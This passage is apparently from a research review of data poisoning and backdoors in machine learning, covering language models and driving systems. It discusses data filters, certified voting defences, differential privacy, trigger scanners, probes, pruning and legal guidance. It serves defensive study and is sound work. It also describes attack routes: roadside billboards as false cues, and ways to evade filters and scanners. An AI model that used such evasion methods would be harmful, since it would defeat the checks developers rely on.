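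NIST cites a proof that developers cannot distinguish backdoors from natural features of the data without assuming something about the attack. A model may learn that a yellow square means "speed limit" in the same way it learns that a red octagon means "stop". A developer who assumes that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data can search for it, but a careful attacker will try to make that assumption false.

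### Filtering text for language models

Filters for pre-training text mostly check how a document is written. Zhang and colleagues measured how well such filters catch output from Poison Fountain. Three annotators checked a sample of the code by hand and found errors, such as broken logic or misused programming interfaces, in 66.5% of the files. A public filtering pipeline for code kept 93.6% of the Poison Fountain files and 95.0% of ordinary files from GitHub. Among the hand-checked files that the pipeline kept, 65.2% were faulty, so filtering barely reduced the share of faulty files.

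Results for text varied widely between three public pipelines. The table shows the share of documents that each one kept.

| Documents | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Ordinary crawled pages, before filtering | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

Two of the pipelines kept a larger share of the poison than of the ordinary web, partly because only 28.1% of the crawled pages were in English. DCLM removed nearly all the poison, but also nearly all the genuine documentation. Most of the poison the pipelines rejected failed a rule requiring most words to contain a letter, which doesn't test whether a text is true.

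Small changes in format can matter more than content. Zhang and colleagues built their own version of the maze pages that trap crawlers. FineWeb's pipeline kept 91.9% of these pages when each paragraph ended with a full stop and 16.4% when it didn't.

They also ran three published poisoning attacks through the filters, including Rando and Tramèr's backdoor. Unlike Poison Fountain, these attacks are known to change models. The filters kept poisoned and clean versions at rates that never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points.

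Some pipelines discard text with high perplexity, meaning text that is hard for a language model to predict. This can catch random characters but miss fluent falsehoods, which are often easy to predict. Poison Fountain's text had a median perplexity of 31, compared with 42 for FineWeb. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a similar failure with fine-tuning data. A filter set to flag fewer than 5% of clean examples caught 2.8% of the poisoned ones in one task and none in two others.

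The same paper tested a filter that looks for examples on which a partly trained model has a high loss. In two of the three tasks, virtually every poisoned example had a lower loss than the clean ones. A filter that removed low-loss examples would have caught nearly all the poison, but a developer wouldn't know in advance whether to remove high-loss or low-loss examples, and an attacker could change the wording to evade the filter.

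Filters work against some poisons. *Winter Soldier* (2025) describes crafted text that secretly marks a model during pre-training, so that data owners can later tell whether somebody used their data. A quality classifier rated all of these texts as low quality. But the researchers hadn't tried to make them hard to detect, so the result is weak evidence of how well filters would work against an attacker who had.

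Zhang and colleagues recommend checking whether code runs properly, whether the functions it calls exist, and whether factual claims are true. These checks address the actual problem but take far more work than counting symbols. Based on this study, language models can't yet replace human checkers for this work. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, six models' agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, while the annotators' agreement with each other was 0.92.

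Developers can also block addresses that people publicly identify as sources of poison. This takes little effort, and Zhang and colleagues found all three sources in their crawl study through Reddit posts, but it doesn't stop poison from sources that nobody has disclosed. Hu and colleagues suggest giving less weight to anonymous web text, but they conclude that developers can't guarantee clean data and should also monitor what a finished agent does.

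### Finding false cues in driving data

Filters designed for text won't find a billboard that always matches a traffic light, because nothing in the recording is false. A maker could look for scenery that predicts the answer too well, or keep the model from learning from it. Both proposals are untested, including in the billboard and cone experiments.

Collecting data at different times helps with objects that stay in place. A shop sign beside a traffic light appears with red, yellow and green in turn, so the model can't use it to predict the colour. If an attacker puts cones beside a left-hand bend, recordings from other weeks will show the same bend without them, unless the attacker keeps them there for as long as the maker collects data. But more visits don't expose an electronic billboard that always changes with the light. Recordings from streets the attacker can't reach help only by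 adding examples that favour relying on the lamp.

A maker could also use software to list the objects in every recording and search for any that nearly always appear with one colour. If the three colours were equally common, an unrelated object would appear with the same colour on all of $m$ separate visits with probability

$$3 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^m = \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^{m-1}.$$

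After ten visits, this chance is about 1 in 20,000, so a search through 100,000 kinds of object would still raise about five false alarms. After 15 visits, it would probably raise none. The maker has to count visits rather than images because a single stop at a light can produce hundreds of nearly identical frames.

Some objects predict the colour for good reasons, so a person would have to review what the search finds. For example, cars ahead have their brake lights on when the signal is red, and pedestrian signals change with the traffic lights. An attacker could try to avoid detection by using a combination of two common objects, which would be much harder to search for. They could also try sometimes showing the wrong picture, but that would weaken the false pattern.

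Cropping images to the traffic light removes most billboards before training, but it also removes surroundings that show which lane the light controls and whether a police officer is directing traffic. A less drastic method is to hide or replace random parts of the scenery during training, so that the light is the only clue that stays reliable. The software that does this has to locate the light correctly, or it will sometimes hide the light too.

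Masking is poorly suited to models that predict traffic because it hides other vehicles, which the models use to make their predictions. In tests by Messaoud and colleagues, hiding most of the other vehicles gave only partial protection.

### Official guidance and law

The NSA guidance is not binding. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, co-wrote it with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) announced it on 22 May and recommended it to defence contractors, government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure.

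Besides signatures and provenance records, the agencies recommend publishing hashes, randomising or delaying snapshots, and searching for unusual examples. They advise against using web-crawled data for now if an organisation can't check it properly. They also want suppliers to certify that their data contain no known poison, which would help only with poison that somebody has already found.

Two pieces of advice from NSA and its partners don't work well for backdoors. The first is to add clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison, but Souly and colleagues later found that extra clean data made little difference when the trigger was rare. The second is to treat a sudden change in a system's performance as a sign of an attack and a gradual one as a sign of ordinary changes in its input, but a backdoor may not cause either kind of change until someone uses the trigger.

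NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the institute's taxonomy of attacks, is a voluntary reference too. It is frank about the weaknesses of the defences.

Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act, which is binding, requires high-risk AI systems to include measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate their training data, including data poisoning. It doesn't prescribe a particular method. A 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

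Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars, which have their own approval rules, but the EU has to take the act's requirements into account when it writes new rules for them. To get a new type of vehicle approved under UN Regulation 155, a car maker must show that it manages cybersecurity risks throughout the vehicle's life. The regulation's list of threats mostly covers vehicles, their communications and software updates, and the servers that support them. ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary 2024 specification on the safety of AI in road vehicles, covers how makers choose and check their datasets, but it mainly addresses errors rather than deliberate attacks.

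The AI Act's wording is broad enough to cover poisoning through public behaviour, but the Act doesn't mention it. NSA and its partners discuss web pages and user feedback, but not the behaviour of people a system observes. The closest example in NIST's taxonomy comes from industrial plants, where some attack detectors retrain on the plant's sensor signals. An attacker can feed in false signals during training so that the detector later misses a real attack. That attacker has to corrupt the plant's sensors, whereas someone can stage a scene in front of a recording car without tampering with its sensors.

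## What can be done during and after training?

Filters and provenance records will miss some poisoned data, so a developer can also train in a way that limits the damage, or check and repair the finished model. A **certified defence** is a training method with a proof that a given prediction can't change if an attacker poisons at most a stated number of examples.

### Letting separate models vote

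Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split the training set into $k$ parts, trained a separate model on each, and had the models vote on every new input. They assigned each example to a part using a hash of that example alone, so adding a poisoned example doesn't move any others and can change only one model.

Suppose the winning answer gets $n_1$ votes and the runner-up gets $n_2$. In the worst case, each poisoned example takes one vote from the winner and gives it to the runner-up, so the gap shrinks by two. The winner therefore stays ahead against up to

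$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

poisoned examples, where $t$ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 if it would lose one.

If 1,000 models vote 600 to 300, with the other 100 votes spread over other answers, $r$ is 150 (or 149 if the runner-up wins ties). The guarantee doesn't cover 250 poisoned examples, the number in the gibberish experiment, because they could turn the vote into 350 to 550. They might not, though, because the proof assumes that one poisoned example is enough to control a model's vote, which is often untrue.

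Replacing an existing example counts as one removal and one addition, so it can affect two models. The same vote therefore covers only 75 replacements, such as pictures swapped on an expired domain.

Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs. The last column shows how many poisoned examples an attacker could add before the share of test images with a correct, guaranteed answer fell to half.

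| Dataset | Training images | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Poisoned examples tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 23.20% | 44.52% | None |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
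| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

More models allow a larger gap in votes, but each one learns from less data. That tradeoff is worthwhile for digits, but for photographs accuracy falls so far that the guarantee gets weaker. Rare cases are affected most. If a sign appears in only 20 training images, about two thirds of 50 models will have no example of it in their training data. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar objection to this kind of defence, because many features that a model needs appear in only a few examples.

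The method works much better when the attacker can change only labels. Every model can then learn from all the pictures without their labels, and only the labels need to be divided among the models. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, this version tolerated 392 changed labels and was 89.02% accurate. It could help against a dishonest annotator, but not against uploaded pictures, because it assumes nobody has tampered with the pictures.

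Voting is impractical for large language models. No vote among $k$ models can tolerate more than $k/2$ poisoned examples, so protecting against 250 poisoned documents takes at least 500 models, even if they all agree. If the leading answer gets 60% of the votes and the runner-up gets 30%, it takes about 1,667. The 13-billion-parameter model in the 250-document experiment was trained on 260 billion tokens. Split among 1,667 models, that is about 156 million tokens each, which is enough for a model with about 8 million parameters by the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. The developer could make each model larger, but would then have to run 1,667 large, poorly trained models for every answer. Open-ended answers are also hard to put to a vote, because two models rarely write the same paragraph.

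Partitioning may be close to the best method of its kind. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on how much poison any learning method can tolerate. If the conjecture is right, partitioning comes within a constant factor of that limit, provided the individual models learn from as little data as possible.

A car maker could adapt the method by giving all the recordings from one junction to the same model. An attacker with billboards at three junctions could then change at most three votes, however many images the cars recorded there. The maker would need recordings from enough junctions to train each model well. The experiments described here didn't test this version.

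### Limiting each example's influence

**Differentially private training** limits how much any one example can affect the finished model. Researchers developed it to protect the people whose data a model learns from, but the limit applies to an attacker's examples too. At each step, the developer shortens any example's gradient that is longer than a limit $C$, then adds random noise $z$:

$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \,\min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\right) + z\right).$$

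Here $B$ is the number of examples in the batch and $g_i$ is the gradient from example $i$. The noise hides most of what a single shortened gradient could do. In its simplest form, the resulting guarantee is

$$\Pr[\text{outcome with the example}] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[\text{outcome without it}].$$

The outcome can be any property of the finished model, such as whether it misreads a particular sign. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives a stronger guarantee but requires more noise. Practical versions also allow a small extra probability, which complicates the formula.

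The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of poisoned examples grows. With $m$ of them, the factor applies $m$ times and becomes $e^{m\varepsilon}$. Suppose a clean model has a 1% chance of misreading the sign and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. One poisoned example can raise the chance to at most 1.1%, and ten can raise it to at most 2.7%. With 47, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. To keep the chance below 10% against 250 poisoned examples, $\varepsilon$ would have to be about 0.009, which would probably require so much noise that a large model would learn very little.

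An attack can still fail after the bound stops being useful, because it describes the worst case. But limiting each example's influence makes it harder for a model to learn from rare, genuine examples, such as five clips of an unusual junction. In the tests on trajectory models, shortening gradients and adding noise hardly reduced the backdoor's success.

A developer can also apply the limit to everything one account contributes, so that 200 votes from that account count as a single example. This requires more noise and, like other limits on accounts, does little against an attacker with hundreds of accounts.

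### Searching for the trigger

Once training is over, a developer can try to work out what a backdoor's trigger looks like. Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method for image classifiers, searches for the smallest patch that makes the model put any picture into a chosen class $y$:

$$\min_{m,\,p} \; \sum_x \mathcal{L}\big((1-m)\odot x + m \odot p,\; y\big) + \lambda \|m\|_1.$$

Here $m$ marks where the patch goes, $p$ is its pattern, $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the model answers $y$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for a large patch. The developer repeats the search for every class. If a tiny square makes the model label almost any traffic sign "speed limit", while every other class requires a large patch, the square is suspicious. The method assumes that triggers are small, so it can miss a large or irregular object used as a trigger.

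This approach doesn't transfer easily to language models. A program can adjust a pixel gradually, but it can only replace a word with another word, and the defender doesn't know what output the attacker wants. According to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), searches for the trigger and the output together don't converge on an answer. A method called BAIT searches only for the output. It gives the model an ordinary prompt and a possible first token of the attacker's output, then checks whether the model assigns unusually high probability to the continuation.

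Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft that searches text the model has memorised. It first prompts the model with the markers that normally come just before a user's message, using 510 different settings for generating text. Backdoored models often respond with pieces of their poisoned training data, including the trigger. The scanner collects strings that appear repeatedly and gives each candidate $x$ the score

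$$L(x) = \text{average over prompts of } \; a\,L_{\text{attention}} + b\,L_{\text{entropy}} + c\,L_{\text{divergence}},$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are weights. A low score is suspicious. The first term is low when the model processes the candidate almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The second is low when the candidate makes the output very predictable, and the third when it makes the model's usual answer unlikely. The scanner then tries the ten lowest-scoring candidates on ordinary prompts and flags the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

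The researchers tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of 41 models that repeat a fixed insult when given the trigger, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also flagged five of six models that write insecure code. The false-alarm rate is uncertain because there were so few clean models. If the true rate were 20%, the scanner would still flag none of the 13 about 5% of the time.

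The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Even an attacker who can only contribute data could make the backdoor more exact by adding training examples in which inputs that only resemble the trigger have no effect.

All the poisoned models in this test learned their backdoors through fine-tuning. The test doesn't cover models that saw a few hundred poisoned pages among billions during pre-training, which might memorise those pages less well. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the scanner also needs the model's files, works best when the backdoor produces a fixed output, and hasn't been tried on models that handle pictures.

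Scanners are much less useful when there is no fixed trigger phrase. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tested a released scanner on 18 models poisoned to give biased answers in certain tasks. The scanner flagged none of them, although its output for all 18 contained biased text. Their median suspicion score was slightly lower than that of the clean models. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the trigger was a topic and a way of writing about it. Only one of the 512 texts the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers defined by meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their methods worked on simple test models but failed in more realistic settings, even though the researchers already knew what the backdoor did.

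The largest test suggests that even short triggers can be hard to find. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters for *ToxScreen*. They tried about 24,000 random tokens on each model, with roughly 150 prompts per token. They included the real trigger among the candidates, but it ranked first in only 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. In one model, 97% of random tokens produced the attacker's result, so the ranking could not identify the trigger. Gradient-based searches never found the planted trigger, though they did find other phrases that broke the model's safeguards.

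An attacker who knows how a scanner works may be able to defeat it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a scanner that examines a model's parameters without running the model. On two small models, the scanner identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. When the attacker trained the model to score well on the scanner's own test, the scanner found neither of two backdoors. But someone who only uploads data couldn't do this, because it requires control of the training loss.

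False alarms also matter when a platform scans thousands of models. *TokenScanner* (2026), which checks small add-on files that adapt image generators, detected 96.55% of the backdoored files and wrongly flagged 10.95% of the clean ones. At those rates, if 10 of 10,000 files on a platform were backdoored, it would flag nearly all 10, along with about 1,094 clean files that someone would have to check.

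### Watching the model's internal activity

Instead of searching for the trigger beforehand, a developer can monitor a model in use with a probe. This is a simple classifier that uses the numbers inside the model as it processes a prompt to estimate whether something unusual is happening. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises earlier tests in which such probes rated a case where the model was about to misbehave as more suspicious than an ordinary one more than 99% of the time. Some of these probes were trained on general contrasts that contained no information about the trigger.

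This kind of probe can detect a backdoor only when the trigger appears, so it can't certify that a model is free of backdoors before release. The test models were also deliberately trained to have backdoors in a controlled setting, and naturally occurring data may produce less distinct signals.

Detecting the trigger doesn't always make it possible to stop the behaviour. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers made models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters switch from English to French or German after certain words. Some internal features separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but changing those features didn't necessarily stop the switch. Removing other features later in the model's processing did suppress it.

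### Repairing a poisoned model

The simplest repair is to keep training on clean data, which removed some of the language-model backdoors described earlier but left others in place. In earlier work cited by Bullwinkel and colleagues, training on inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour made backdoors harder to detect. A variant of this training disturbs the model's internal numerical values, so the developer doesn't need to know the trigger. It reportedly removed backdoors better in the models tested. Forethought lists a related open question, whether a developer who plants ten known triggers and trains the model to ignore them could also stop it responding to the unknown one.

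**Pruning** removes parts of a network in the hope that a backdoor depends on fewer of them than the model's general abilities do. Hughes and colleagues found this was true of some backdoors. When they removed half of the attention heads (the parts that relate words to one another), the success rate of a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests fell from about 21% to 10%. The models kept about three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test.

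Pruning failed against a backdoor that made answers strongly negative. Removing half of the models' parts cut the backdoor's success rate from 46% to about 26%, but it also lowered the models' score on a knowledge test from 58% to about 44%. When 90% were removed, the success rate rose to between 61% and 81%, and the models did no better than guessing on the knowledge test. A developer who prunes a model without knowing what its backdoor does could therefore make the backdoor more effective.

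If the developer knows which examples were poisoned, they can use **unlearning**, which means trying to give the model the parameters it would have had without those examples. They can do this exactly by deleting the examples and training again. Resuming from a copy of the model saved before the first poisoned example saves little time if 250 are scattered at random, because the first then appears on average about 0.4% of the way through training. Levine and Feizi's voting method reduces the retraining needed for exact unlearning, since removing 250 examples means retraining at most 250 of the models that vote.

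Faster methods adjust the finished model, for example by training it to do worse on the poisoned examples. This can damage related knowledge, and the developer still has to find enough of the poison. If an attacker planted 500 documents and the developer finds half, the remaining 250 could be enough for a backdoor like the one in the gibberish experiment.

### Tracing an error to its training examples

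To find the examples behind a bad output, a developer can measure how the output changes when different examples are missing. Khaddaj and colleagues did this with **datamodels**, which approximate a model's output on an input $z$ as a sum:

$$f(z; S') \approx \sum_{i \in S'} w_{z,i}.$$

Here $S'$ is the set of examples used for training, and $w_{z,i}$ is how much example $i$ raises or lowers the output. If a model reads a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, the examples with the largest weights for that answer are the most likely causes.

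To estimate the weights, the researchers trained 100,000 small networks per experiment, each on a random part of CIFAR-10. If each network took a minute to train, a single computer would need 69 days for one experiment. Training a large language model that many times is not feasible.

The method can also fail when there is too much poison. In one experiment, the attacker poisoned 5% of the images, or 2,500. A random half of the dataset still contained about 1,250 of them, more than the backdoor needed, so adding or removing some made no difference. The measure separated poisoned from clean images only a little better than chance. Training on 30% of the data instead of half solved the problem, but a developer wouldn't know the right share in advance.

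Khaddaj and colleagues also used the weights to find and remove poison without starting from a bad output. In one test, 1.5% of the training images were poisoned, and the model classified only 19.90% of triggered images correctly. After the researchers removed the 10% of training images that looked most suspicious and retrained the model, this rose to 85.06%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 86.64% to 85.05%. At least 4,250 of the 5,000 removed images were not poisoned. Spectral signatures, the outlier method described in the previous section, raised accuracy on triggered images to only 30.99%.

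### When a trigger looks like any other feature

Developers can't distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature without some assumption. Khaddaj and colleagues support this claim with argument and examples, but their formal proofs are only about their own method for finding poison. In one example, they pasted hats onto pictures of cats and kept the correct labels. The trained model then tended to label other animals and objects with hats on as cats. The poisoned pictures were plausible, and a dataset could contain many cats in hats by accident.

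Finding a trigger doesn't prove that anyone planted it, because triggers can also arise without an attacker. For example, adding a tennis ball to a picture makes models trained on ImageNet, a large public dataset, more likely to answer "tennis ball". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that, in models trained on clean data, most known kinds of planted backdoor have natural counterparts.

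For the billboard attack, this means that the recordings alone can't show whether a picture beside a traffic light is a trap, a coincidence or a useful clue. However, the developer also knows that the lamp determines the right answer and an advertisement doesn't. The argument rules out a detector that works without such knowledge, but the developer can still use the test described earlier, in which the scenery changes and the lamp stays the same. They don't need to know whether somebody put the picture there on purpose, because an accidental false cue is dangerous too.

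The detector that Khaddaj and colleagues propose may be less suitable for billboards. It depends on the trigger being the strongest feature in the data, which is expected partly because a clean model would do badly on the poisoned examples. During data collection, a model trained without the billboards can still identify the lamp's colour, so the billboards may add little. The detector did find poisoned images in two clean-label tests without adversarial changes to the pictures, but those were small photographs of single objects, not street scenes.

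### Backdoors designed to be undetectable

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves a stronger limit on testing, but for a stronger attacker, one who trains the model. In the paper's example, a bank pays a dishonest company to train a model that approves loans. The company adds a hidden check that changes the model's answer when the fine details of an application, such as the last digits of the amount, contain a valid digital signature. Only someone with the secret key can make a valid signature, so testers have no practical way to find even one input for which the check changes the answer.

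For some simple types of model, the researchers also hide a backdoor from someone who can inspect the parameters and the training data. The company follows the normal training procedure but secretly chooses its supposedly random numbers. Both results rely on standard assumptions that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice.

Someone who puts objects beside a road doesn't control the model's design or the random numbers, and their cue has to be visible to a camera. Goldwasser and colleagues write that backdoors planted through data poisoning would probably not be undetectable in their strict sense, because spectral methods might reveal them. But spectral signatures missed most of the poison in the test above. The proof doesn't apply to roadside cues, so it isn't evidence that they are either impossible or easy to find.

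Some remedies for a dishonest company don't help against a roadside attacker either. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the company could prove it ran the training correctly. A car maker that trained on recordings of the billboards would pass that check, because it did run the training correctly, but on scenes the attacker had altered. They also suggest adding random noise to each input to disrupt the fine details that a backdoor relies on. This works only if the developer knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are. A billboard can fill more of the image than the traffic light, so noise strong enough to hide the billboard would also hide the light.
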